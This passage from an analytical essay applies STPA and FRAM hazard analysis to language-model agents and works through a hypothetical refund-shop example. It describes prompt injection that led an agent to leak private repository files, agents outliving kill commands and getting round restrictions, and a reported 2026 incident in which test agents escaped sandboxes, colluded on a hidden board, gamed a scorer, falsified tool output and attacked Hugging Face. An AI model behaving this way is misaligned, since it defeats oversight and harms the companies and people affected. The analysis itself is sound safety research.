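Speed beyond oversight (H-6) is the clearest case. One human unsafe control action (UCA) is that the safety team kills the agent only after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues attribute this delay to a slow decision procedure or a late signal, and attribute both to latency in the system. This explanation nearly restates H-6, but they link the late kill to excess permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, not to H-6.

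H-6 is assigned inconsistently across the two sides of this table. An analyst could defend omitting it from the late kill, because a UCA has to lead to its hazard, and slow oversight is the cause of the late kill, not its result. But the same objection applies to the two entries that do have H-6, writing code after a stop order and running shell commands beyond the task, since neither slows the oversight pipeline.

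The links to H-3 have the same problem. They belong to three commands that humans fail to give: the engineer does not revoke excessive permissions, and the safety team does not kill an agent that is producing harmful output or replace that output. Filtered monitoring data could explain why the safety team does not act, but its inaction does not cause the filtering. The agent could cause it, because an agent with write access could change the logging code so that another program summarises alerts before anyone reads them. The zero in the agent's column is therefore a gap in the analysis.

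H-7 is the hazard that most plausibly follows from the model's role. A model can influence its own tests only if something it produces reaches them, and in this diagram the obvious route is its code. But a person can open that route by leaving the agent with write access to the evaluation code. The analysis lists five hazards for an engineer who fails to remove excess permissions, and H-7 could reasonably have been a sixth.

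Elsewhere, the paper links two of these hazards the other way round, connecting H-6 to drift in the policies that people set and H-3 to the explanations the agent writes for its code. According to the paper, the agent outpaces intervention most acutely during long autonomous runs, and there the paper treats the agent as a controlled process.

The human entries also follow a pattern too regular for each one to have been judged separately. The nine entries where a person acts too late or not at all have both H-1 and H-2. The seven where a person acts needlessly or too early have exactly H-4 and H-5. The agent's two omissions, not writing code and not running a necessary command, also have the pair H-4 and H-5.

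Killing a healthy agent does not seem to lead to H-4 or H-5. The safety constraint for H-4 requires safeguards to "match or exceed" the model's capabilities, so too much restraint would satisfy it. A needless kill also does not give the agent a task beyond its validation. It harms the company by stopping work the company needs, which could lead to lost revenue (L-4), but none of the eight hazards describes that state.

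Another entry reads "Changes permissions when model permissions are appropriate". An engineer who widens appropriate permissions gives the agent more than it needs, which is H-1 by definition, but the entry lists only H-4 and H-5. Splitting the command into granting and revoking permissions would probably have made the omission of H-1 noticeable.

Several of the hazards describe weak safeguards rather than dangerous states, which makes the links to them subjective. Slow oversight, filtered monitoring and poorly matched safeguards can all be present before anyone gives an unsafe command. A late kill and an out-of-scope shell command would both lead to a hazard such as "Unauthorised code is running on the company's systems", so both sides of the table would share it.

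A difference in the wording of the UCAs is more likely to come from the role. For all five human commands, the "given" entry describes needless intervention, such as killing an agent that is working normally. The agent's "given" entries are about what its commands contain, such as code with a backdoor or shell commands outside its task. The commands themselves partly explain this, because an agent's commands have much more content than a kill switch does. But chat commands also have content, and an engineer under pressure might tell the agent to delete a failing security test. No entry covers a dangerous request like that. In the table, people err only by restraining the agent too little, too late or too much.

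### From 250 scenarios to 35 archetypes

For the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate loss scenarios for each UCA in each of Thomas's four classes. It produced about 250. They report independent verification of the scenarios but do not describe it. The scenarios were too specific to characterise easily, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into general patterns, which they call archetypes. The text reports approximately 30 archetypes, but the table lists 35.

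Each archetype lists the UCAs it explains. Sorting them by who gives the command produces this result:

| Class | Where the problem starts | Archetypes | Explain a human UCA | Explain an agent UCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller's own behaviour | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Feedback to the controller | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | The path of the command | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | The controlled process | 9 | 8 | 3 |
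| Total | | 35 | 34 | 13 |

The analysis does not apply any of the seven archetypes for commands that fail in transit to the agent's own commands. Yet a tool call can fail because of a broken connection, a wrong target, a rate limit or lock, or another controller who has to pass the command on. For example, a shell command can run in the wrong directory, and a change to a file can fail because another process has locked it. The company's own rules also add an intermediary, because a person usually has to approve commands outside the permitted list.

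Suppose an agent notices that it has introduced a security flaw and issues a command to undo the change, but the command is waiting in an approval queue. If the agent isn't clearly told that the command is pending, its process model will show a repaired codebase, and it may tell the engineer that the problem is solved.

The original set probably included some scenarios of this kind. The 22 UCAs and four classes make 88 combinations, so 250 scenarios average nearly three per combination. If they were spread evenly, about 17 would be class 3 scenarios for the agent's commands. The published archetypes do not show whether the model that generated the scenarios skipped these or the model that grouped them lost the connection.

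The grouping step could easily have had this effect, because the result depends on what counts as the same item. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared two rules for matching the contents of hazard analyses, one based on shared words and the other on meaning. Match rates for losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints were 43 to 61 percentage points lower under the word-based rule. A set of 250 scenarios could therefore shrink to 35 groups or to a very different number, depending on the rule the model applied.

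The analysis explains the agent's most serious UCA, writing code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content, least well. It traces this UCA to a single archetype, in which a controller trusts the controlled process too much after good past performance and stops examining its output. This describes a careless human reviewer well but does little to explain why a model would write a backdoor. By contrast, the analysis traces the safety team's failure to kill an agent that is producing harmful output to 11 archetypes, including incentives, bureaucracy, poor monitoring and a flood of routine data.

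At least one missing explanation was already on the list. An archetype in class 2 covers false or fabricated feedback, which for a coding agent would include instructions that an attacker hides in a file or a web page, but it traces only to missing human commands. Another archetype describes output that is safe on its own but creates a vulnerability when combined with existing code. It traces only to the entry in which the agent writes no code, where there is no output to combine. That trace seems to have been meant for the entry on harmful code.

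### When the agent's commands weaken control over it

Some archetypes depend on the agent being both controller and controlled process. In one, an engineer kills the agent, but a program the agent started earlier keeps running. In another, the agent detects the termination signal and acts before the shutdown is complete. In a third, the agent meets a restriction and finds a way around it. In each case, something the agent does as a controller reduces the effect of a command it receives as a controlled process. The research agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* is a similar example, because it could store information in files that would survive a memory reset.

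An analyst who examined only the human's commands would treat the surviving program as a process that fails to respond to a kill command. An analyst who examined only the agent's commands might regard starting a background program as routine, since developers do it constantly. The danger appears when the analyst considers both sets of commands together. A useful UCA would be "The agent starts a program that keeps running after the agent is terminated". An engineer could prevent this by making the sandbox close every program when the agent stops.

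Carlucci and colleagues do not make this connection in their table. They trace the surviving program to the engineer's missing kill command, not to any of the agent's shell commands. To make full use of the double role, an analyst could take each human command and ask which of the agent's own commands could delay it, block it or make it ineffective.

### What FRAM adds

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. Analysts using FRAM model a system as activities, called functions, and connect two functions when the output of one affects the other. They consider how the quality and timing of each output vary in ordinary work. Harm can arise when several functions are near the edge of acceptable performance at the same time, even if none has failed.

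The model of the coding agent has six functions. A developer uses the agent, the agent generates and runs code, reviewers and automated checks integrate the code, and a monitoring team examines the agent's activity. In the background, one function supplies computing infrastructure and another sets policies and permissions. From this, the analysts derived four patterns:

- **Correlated drift:** Policies loosen over time as people grant exceptions, delete alerts that never fire and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. The same policies govern all the other controls, so the controls weaken together (H-4, H-6).
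- **Model swap:** A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one (H-4, H-5).
- **Codebase saturation:** The agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until they become the standard for judging its later work (H-7).
- **Anchored review:** The agent's explanation arrives with its code and shapes how the reviewer reads it (H-2, H-3).

In the drift and swap patterns, the agent is a governed process. Saturation requires it to be a controller as well, because it writes the material that people later use to control it. Saturation is a slower version of the program that survives a kill command, and no individual change has to be harmful. If the agent consistently overlooks one kind of error, the tests it writes will miss that error too.

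In the fourth pattern, the model is an advisor. The developer submits the agent's code as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared codebase, which includes the agent's account of what the code does and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads this account first tends to confirm the stated intention instead of evaluating the code independently. They add that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

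The human reviewer has little other information. Monitoring takes place after a session ends, so the monitoring team's risk score may arrive after the change has entered the codebase. In the company description that the analysts wrote for STECA, an AI reviewer also screens changes before people see them, so the human reviewer may receive advice from two models with similar blind spots.

The STPA diagram cannot produce this pattern because it has no command for accepting a change. The omission is surprising because the paper's glossary gives "approve PR" (pull request) as an example of a control action, and H-2 covers output that nobody has properly checked. Adding the command would give the reviewer a row, with an entry such as "The reviewer approves a change that contains a backdoor (H-2)". The agent's explanation would then be one possible cause in the fourth step, like the advice to the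 clerk in the refund example.

FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is a poor fit for an agent that deliberately evades its controls. It also normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, an assumption the analysts had to drop for a language model. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe work as people actually do it, but Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions. A language model helped suggest the patterns, and the analysts discarded two early ones, including one in which the agent leaked data through side effects, which proved unrealistic under the assumed safeguards.

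### Does the explanation anchor the reviewer?

Carlucci and colleagues do not measure the anchoring effect and say that only the developers have the data to judge its severity. Research on code review and on AI advice gives mixed support for the effect.

The explanations can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents write pull request descriptions without human oversight and that these descriptions can misstate what the code does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation accepted AI answers more often and trusted the AI more than people who had only the source document. The paper suggests that participants may have accepted the easy answer when checking it was hard.

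Other results suggest the opposite. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI requests and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for them. The share who would block approval while doubts remained was 19.4% for human requests and 43.9% for AI ones. These are self-reports, and a suspicious reviewer can still be anchored, because the explanation may determine which parts of the code look suspicious.

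In a study by Singh and co-workers, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. An agent that makes large, intricate changes could therefore get errors past a reviewer whether or not its explanation is persuasive.

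An explanation may also help reviewers find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with AI help. Those who saw a model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 60% for the model alone. They also did better than the other groups when the model was wrong, but recovered from only 47.5% of its errors. These questions are short and self-contained, though, while a pull request reviewer has to judge how a change affects code that may not be on the screen.

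Anchoring also can only happen if somebody reads the request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that occurs. Carlucci and colleagues' hypothetical company ordinarily requires human review, so its practice may be better than the average in these studies.

A company could test the pattern by planting known flaws in some of the agent's changes. Half of the reviewers would see the agent's explanation first, and the other half would record their judgement of the code before reading the explanation. If the second group found more of the flaws, the company could show reviewers the explanation only after they had recorded a judgement. If the second group found fewer, the explanation would be helping reviewers more than it misled them, and hiding it would weaken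 the check.

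## Which features of a language-model agent do the diagrams handle badly?

Many of the gaps in these analyses come from a missing row or a careless link, which a more patient analyst could fix. Others come from the diagram itself. Engineers developed STPA on machines such as the metro train, where each wire carries one kind of signal, each controller has a handful of commands, and the controllers in the diagram will still be running the train a year later. An analyst can't rely on any of this with a language-model agent.

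### Feedback that works as an instruction

On the train, the wire that carries the speed reading cannot carry an order to open the doors. The reading changes the computer's stored value for speed, and the computer applies its rule to that value to decide what to do. An agent receives its standing instructions, the user's task and its tool results as one stretch of text, so a tool result can change both what the agent treats as true and what it tries to do.

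Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which an agent took in text containing planted instructions, then read files from a private repository and published their contents in a public code change.

Every connection shown in a typical diagram of this agent worked. The agent could read the files and publish, and the text it received was a faithful copy of what somebody had written. Thomas's class 2 covers feedback that misrepresents the process, which this text did not do. An analyst could still find the problem through class 1, which includes how a controller interprets its inputs, or through the handbook's security check for injected signals. But both belong to the fourth step, and until then the arrow from the tool looks like any other feedback arrow.

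One of the archetypes that Carlucci and colleagues trace to the agent's out-of-scope shell commands comes close to describing a planted instruction. In it, a controller acts on outside information that was accurate in its original context but does not apply to the current one. A planted instruction differs because its author wants the agent to act on it.

The analyst can add an extra controller to the diagram for anyone who can write text that the agent reads, with a dashed command arrow to the agent. These people have no authority over the agent, so they are not controllers under the handbook's definition, but drawing them is useful because it brings the planted instruction into the third step. One entry might read "An outsider instructs the agent to publish a file while the agent can read private code". The company cannot constrain the outsider, so the constraint has to apply to the agent's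 surroundings, as Doshi and colleagues' flow rules do. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* partly takes this approach. It treats taking in an outside description as a control action and lists a tampered description among its hazards.

Barrett and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an agent pursuing its own goals might manipulate the check on who is giving commands and then ignore its real controller as an impostor. On the train, the wiring identifies the sender, but for an agent the analyst should note beside each command arrow what tells the agent who sent the command and whether ordinary text could imitate it.

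### What the agent believes

An engineer can read the door computer's stored values and ask the driver what they thought was happening. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the process it gained in training, but then consider only human controllers. A refund agent's knowledge of a particular order comes from the text it is given, so an analyst has to consider both its training and that text. The text is easy to read, but it shows only what the agent could have learned from it.

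Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which may give a view of the process model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied on the agents' raw reasoning to investigate the attack, analysing about 1,300 transcripts that included it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

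The agents' reasoning revealed a false belief (in STPA terms, a flawed process model) that explains much of what they did. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the automated scorer wanted, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents spent days trying to defeat it, and that effort led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

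The evidence has weaknesses, though, because the investigators could not always tell what a passage of reasoning meant and delegated much of the reading to AI. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

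The agents had also falsified tool output in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples the investigators saw were small. This affected the record of actions, which an analyst needs in order to check the agents' reasoning.

An agent's stated reasoning is therefore better evidence that it holds a belief than that it lacks one. When an agent writes that the scorer will read its transcript and then works for days to hide its cheating, its words and behaviour support each other. But an agent that never mentions wanting to deceive anyone may still want to.

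An analyst can rely less on the agent's stated reasoning by replacing the process-model box with a list of facts the agent needs. For each fact, the analyst records where it appears in the agent's text and what the agent does when the fact changes. For the refund agent, a tester could add an earlier refund to the order record and see whether the agent still pays. If it does, the agent has either missed or ignored the earlier refund, and the safety constraint fails in both cases. The test is weaker if the agent can recognise it as a test and behave differently in use.

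### One command with countless forms

STPA's four types of unsafe control action (UCA) cover every way a command can be unsafe, but only for commands the analyst has listed. The train door has only two commands, while a shell or a web browser accepts too many to list. An analyst who writes one row for "run shell commands", as Carlucci and colleagues do, has to put deleting a file, changing a password and copying a customer list in the same cell.

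A single row can also hide an action that its name does not describe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists a command in which the agent requests data from the file store. The unsafe case it examines for that command is the agent using the store to keep information through a memory reset, which means writing data rather than requesting it. The analyst found this danger by looking beyond the command's name. The entries are also numbered up to six, but the table prints only four, so the full analysis probably had more than one entry in some cells.

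It helps to divide the tool by what its commands do. The entries below are an illustration for a coding agent.

| Effect of the command | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Reads data | The agent reads customer records while its task is to fix a page layout |
| Changes files | The agent deletes a test while that test is the only check on a payment rule |
| Changes access | The agent gives itself write access to the monitoring code |
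| Starts a lasting process | The agent schedules a program that will run after its session has ended |
| Sends data out | The agent uploads a log that contains passwords |
| Contacts other agents | The agent leaves a message for an agent that the company means to isolate |

Effects are easier to list than commands, because the analyst can work back from each hazard to the changes that would cause it. One command may belong in several rows. For example, copying a private file to a public website both reads data and sends it out.

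Two safeguards show why the division should follow effects. The "execute" label that Doshi and colleagues propose has the same problem as the shell row. Carlucci and colleagues' imagined company permits commands by their opening words, but a permitted command can start a program with effects that those words do not reveal. To sort by effect, a company has to check where the effect occurs, such as at the file system or the network connection.

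### Two principals, one agent

Two controllers can act on one process in an STPA diagram. Barrett and colleagues note that the handbook's general diagram of causes includes such secondary controllers, but leave them out of their own analysis. On the train, the driver might ask for the doors to open while a control room orders them to stay shut because there is smoke on the platform. Each command may be reasonable given what its sender knows.

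The third step of STPA examines one command at a time, so a conflict between two commands appears only if the analyst includes one in the context of the other, as in "The driver requests opening while the control room is holding the doors shut." The designers can then add a rule to the door computer that gives the control room priority.

An agent may have no fixed rule for choosing between conflicting instructions. Suppose a shop's standing instructions say that refunds go only to the card that paid, and a clerk tells the agent to use another card because the old one has expired. The developer may have trained the model to follow the shop's instructions first, but training does not guarantee that it will, and a differently worded request might get a different result.

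Carlucci and colleagues' diagram can represent conflicting commands, since the engineer and the safety team both command the agent, but none of their 22 UCAs covers contradictory commands from the two. In the nearest archetypes, each controller assumes the other will deal with a problem, or a command has to pass through another controller, who may delay it or not comply. Another entry has the agent writing code after a stop order, but the engineer gives both the task and the order. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a memory reset interrupts the research agent's work. This is also a conflict between a safeguard and a user's task, though the paper does not analyse it as one.

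Barrett and colleagues place disagreement higher up, among governments and companies. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory, to argue that there may be no fair way to combine these groups' preferences. This could explain why a controller has no constraint to apply, but not what an agent does with two incompatible constraints.

To include conflicts between commands, an analyst could add a row for each pair of commands from different controllers. In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, the engineer has three commands and the safety team has two, so there are only six pairs. One entry might be "The engineer tells the agent to resume after the safety team has stopped it for leaking code". The diagram should also show who sets the order of priority, and a program outside the model should enforce that order for stop commands.

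### Twelve hundred agents

The July 2026 incident began with OpenAI's internal tests of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems.

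OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

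In STPA terms, the coordinator was a controller, because it had a goal, gave commands and received reports. OpenAI could not have drawn it as one beforehand, because it took on this role during the tests. A diagram of the intended system would have shown either separate agents with no arrows between them or a single box for all the agents, which would have hidden any exchange between them.

Two published hazard lists come close:

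| Analysis | Closest entry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | The agent creates unauthorised communication channels | The example is a covert link to an outside service, not to other agents |
| Carlucci and colleagues | The AI works faster than oversight can detect and intervene | Agents acting together |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* also describes one of its monitors as "possibly capable of collusion", but this monitor is a copy of the agent it checks. Barrett and colleagues exclude all interactions between agents.

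Carlucci and colleagues came closest to predicting the incident. In their description of the imagined company, published a month earlier, they noted that models might discover unmonitored channels and that agents might use messages between instances to get round the restrictions on each one. None of their eight hazards includes this, perhaps because their STPA diagram has only one agent.

The same description mentions agents that share findings and code by design, so communication alone is not a hazard. A better wording of the hazard would be "Agents that the company intends to isolate can exchange information". Two agent boxes are enough to make an analyst ask whether an arrow could form between them. The number of agents also matters, because a team that can review one agent's messages may be unable to review a thousand agents' messages.

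Methods outside STPA may help with the missing arrows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how conditions in a deployment lead to failures and then to harm. It separates controls that prevent a failure from those that limit its consequences, and examines which controls a single organisation can apply alone. This matters here because a diagram that stopped at OpenAI's boundary would have left out Hugging Face. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews 62 documented agent failures. Seven belong mainly to a category that includes coordination between agents, and these appear only from 2024 onwards.

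### What an accident investigation would cover

Leveson's companion method for accidents that have already happened is called Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). *AUDITA* (2026) describes it as deliberately blame-free, because investigators ask how and why an accident happened, not who caused it. One web search and one search of the preprint server arXiv found no CAST or STPA study of the incident. CAST is not new to the field, since researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had already presented work on AI incidents in the institute's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025).

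Some of the material for a CAST study is already public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In a control loop, this is feedback that did not lead to a command. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He argues that a long task can create new risks and that each change should prompt a reassessment. In STPA terms, he is describing an outdated process model.

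Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, points out that people decided to switch off specific safeguards, and a CAST study would include that decision. His claim that the AI followed the instructions in its prompt is harder to accept, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Their investigation could not settle the organisational questions, because its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards. METR has also called for independent root-cause investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants them to examine which safeguards were active and how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment. A CAST study would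 also examine who chose the safeguards, what they knew at the time and who could have stopped the tests.

### A model that works against its controllers

Barrett and colleagues argue for using STPA even on a model that tries to deceive the people in charge of it. Analysts have applied the method to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people, who together are far more capable than the executive and some of whom may be deceptive or malicious. It is also hard to inspect how either a person or an AI model reaches a decision.

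They also reply that an AI may differ in kind from a person in its speed, how hard it pushes towards its goal, and the scale on which it can deceive. The July incident supports the points about speed and scale. In the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, people review only tens of cases a week, while the agents in July sent about ten messages a minute.

The agents' cooperation also weakens the comparison with a company. An executive benefits when employees want different things, since one may report another's fraud and few would give up a job to help a colleague's scheme. In July, by contrast, most of the activity came from a single internal model, and some agents accepted their own failure for the sake of the group.

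The evidence of deliberate opposition to people is weaker. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. One of the most severe cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. This finding relies on the agents' stated reasoning and an AI-assisted search, so it is less certain than the count of messages.

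In STPA, "The agent alters the record of its actions while the auditor relies on that record" is an unsafe control action whether the agent is malicious or confused, so the analysis does not need to settle the motive. The fourth step can also include false feedback and a process that does not follow its commands.

Analysts usually look for one explanation at a time, but an adversarial agent could combine several, for instance by altering the record just before a program it has left running takes effect. STPA's definition of a hazard assumes the worst case only for the environment outside the system, and the agent is inside the system.

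An analyst could therefore treat the agent as part of that worst-case environment and assume that it may give any command its permissions allow at the most damaging moment. The agent's reports would also need their own rows, because a model that can predict how its overseers will respond can use a report to steer them. The analyst would then ask what happens if the agent withholds a report, sends a false or late one, or stops reporting too soon.

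Barrett and colleagues add that the analysis can be useful even if no diagram gives people effective control, because it may persuade designers not to build the system. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed a STAMP model is, the more likely people are to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. That risk grows with a capable opponent, which may find a combination of actions that the analysts did not think of.

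## If one agent is drawn in all three ways, how do the hazard lists differ?

An analyst can draw the shop's refund agent in all three roles to see what changes when only the role differs. The shop and its numbers are hypothetical.

The shop sells household goods online. Customers request refunds by writing to its support desk, where a clerk works. A language-model agent reads each request, the order record and the refund rules. An operations team runs the software. The shop refunds each item separately, so refunding a large order takes several payments.

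### Two losses and three hazards

The analyst starts with the losses:

- L-1: The shop loses money.
- L-2: A customer loses money that the shop owes them.

The hazards follow from them. The first two are the ones from the clerk's example, and the third is new:

- H-1: A customer has money from the shop that they are not entitled to (L-1).
- H-2: The legal deadline has passed and a customer is still without a refund that the shop owes (L-2).
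- H-3: The shop's records disagree with what it has paid a customer (L-1, L-2).

H-3 can lead to either loss. If the records omit a payment, the shop may pay twice. If they include a payment that never went out, the shop may turn away a customer it owes.

Leveson and Thomas write a hazard as the system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses, and they advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards. None of the three hazards above mentions the agent, the clerk or the operations team, so the analyst can write them before deciding who issues refunds.

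### Three drawings of one shop

In the first drawing, the agent is a tool controller. It sits above the payment system, sends it refund commands and receives confirmations. The clerk only answers customers who ask to speak to a person.

In the second, the agent is an advisor, and the clerk sends the refund commands after reading its recommendation.

In the third drawing, the agent is a governed process. The operations team, placed above it, limits the size of each refund and can suspend the agent. A dashboard shows the team what the agent has paid. The agent still issues refunds, as in the first drawing, but the analyst now examines the team's commands.

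The first and third drawings therefore show the same arrangement at different levels. The second shows a different arrangement, in which the clerk has the authority to pay instead of the agent.

The table applies the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) to one command from each drawing.

| Type | Refund an order (the agent in the first drawing, the clerk in the second) | Suspend the agent (the operations team in the third drawing) |
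|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent or clerk does not refund a returned order on the last day the law allows (H-2) | The team does not suspend the agent while it is refunding orders that customers have kept (H-1) |
| Given | The agent or clerk refunds an order that the customer has kept (H-1) | The team suspends the agent while refunds are due that day and no clerk is on duty (H-2) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent or clerk refunds an order before the warehouse has opened the returned parcel, which is empty (H-1) | The team suspends the agent half an hour after it starts refunding orders that customers have kept (H-1), or between a payment and its entry in the records (H-3) |
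| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent or clerk stops after refunding one of three returned items (H-2) | The team keeps the agent suspended past customers' deadlines (H-2) |

The first two drawings share a column because their entries are the same. Thomas divides a UCA into the controller, the type, the command and the context. When the clerk takes over refunds, only the controller changes. The context is the actual state of the shop, such as whether a parcel is empty, and that doesn't depend on who issues the refund. The suspension entries concern a different command, but they lead to the same three hazards.

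The larger differences appear in the fourth step, where the analyst asks why each command would occur. One scenario for each drawing shows this.

**The agent refunds an order that the customer has kept.** The delivery company marks a parcel as returned when the customer prints the label, before anyone posts it. The order record copies that mark, so the agent reads "returned" while the customer still has the goods. Nothing has failed, but the feedback is wrong (Thomas's class 2). Thomas's template for turning this type of UCA into a constraint gives "The agent must not refund an order when the customer still has the goods." The shop cannot count on a language model to always obey this, so the payment system should refuse a refund until the warehouse has scanned the parcel.

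**The clerk does not refund a returned order on the last day the law allows.** The clerk can see that the goods came back, but the agent has recommended refusal. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, while overruling it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature. With thirty customers waiting, the clerk accepts. The clerk, as controller, had correct feedback but made the wrong decision (class 1). The constraint is "The clerk must refund an order when the goods are back and the deadline is that day." For the clerk to be able to follow it in practice, the shop has to make rejecting a recommendation as quick as accepting one.

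**The operations team suspends the agent too late.** The dashboard shows only the day's total, so the team mistakes the wrong refunds for a busy afternoon (class 2). The template for late commands leaves the time limit for the shop to work out: "The operations team must suspend the agent within ___ minutes of the first wrong refund."

Some remedies work in more than one drawing. The warehouse scan protects the shop from a careless clerk as well as from a misinformed agent. But the quicker rejection button is useless in the first drawing, because no one there decides whether to press it.

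### What a late suspension costs

Suppose the fault begins at noon and the agent issues 40 wrong refunds an hour, of 50 dollars each. If the team suspends it at 12:30, the agent has paid 20 wrong refunds, or 1,000 dollars:

40 refunds per hour × 0.5 hours × 50 dollars = 1,000 dollars

Each minute of delay costs about 33 dollars. A shop that will accept a loss of 200 dollars per incident can therefore allow six minutes of delay, which is the number that goes in the blank. A half-hour delay is realistic even for organisations with better monitoring than a shop has. The AI company that Carlucci and colleagues describe takes about that long to get a flagged session in front of a person, who then still has to decide and act.

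The agent's role affects how fast this hazard turns into a loss. A clerk who spends five minutes reading each order can pay at most six refunds in half an hour, so the shop loses no more than 300 dollars even if all six are wrong. That limit no longer holds if the clerk approves refunds without reading the orders. Barrett and colleagues expect that when an AI works faster than the people controlling it, it will be especially hard to prevent commands that are badly timed, last too long or end too soon.

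Carlucci and colleagues suggest either slowing down an agent that outpaces its overseers or holding back its outputs until the overseers catch up. Slowing the shop's agent to a quarter of its speed would cut the loss to 250 dollars, but would also slow every legitimate refund. Holding each payment for 30 minutes inconveniences customers very little, and a team that suspends the agent within that time can cancel all 20 wrong refunds.

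The hold works only if the suspension also stops the queue. Otherwise the agent stops but the queued payments still go out half an hour later. One of Carlucci and colleagues' archetypes describes a similar problem, in which automated systems pick up harmful output before the stop command arrives.

Suspending the agent unnecessarily also causes losses. Suppose the team needs 30 minutes to check an alarm, and processing refunds by hand during that time costs 200 dollars in staff pay. If the team suspends the agent first, it spends 200 dollars whether or not the alarm is genuine. If it leaves the agent running while it checks, it loses 1,000 dollars when the alarm is genuine and nothing when it is false. Suspending first is cheaper if more than one alarm in five is genuine. This calculation covers only L-1. If no clerk is on duty and customers miss their deadlines, suspending also causes L-2,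 so the team should require a more reliable alarm before it suspends the agent.

### Why the role should leave the hazards alone

The hazards are the same in all three drawings, but the dangerous commands, causes and remedies differ. This is expected, because in the STPA handbook's method the analyst writes the hazards before drawing anything. For example, a customer having money they are not entitled to is a hazard for the shop however the agent is drawn.

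Barrett and colleagues seem to disagree, writing that the specific nature of the hazards "will depend on the context of the control structure". This is right if the design itself changes. Suppose the clerk needs to see bank details to issue refunds and the agent did not. The shop then gains a hazard, such as "Staff can see bank details that they do not need." The new access creates this hazard, which would exist even if the analyst drew only the operations team.

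The remark is harder to accept as a claim about two drawings of one design, and Barrett and colleagues' method does not require that claim. They want practitioners to build a shared table of causes for each type of control system. Someone using the table brings the hazards from their own system and takes only the possible causes from the table.

The system boundary is a more serious complication. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it to include the parts that the designers have some control over. The shop controls its payments, so its analyst can use H-1. The model's developer does not control them. If the developer's analyst drew the boundary around the model and the recommendation screen, H-1 would fall outside it, and the hazards would have to be about recommendations. Role and boundary are likely to change together, because a company that sells advice often has no say in what the buyer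 does with it. A comparison of the two analyses would then show different hazards for the two roles, although the boundary caused the difference.

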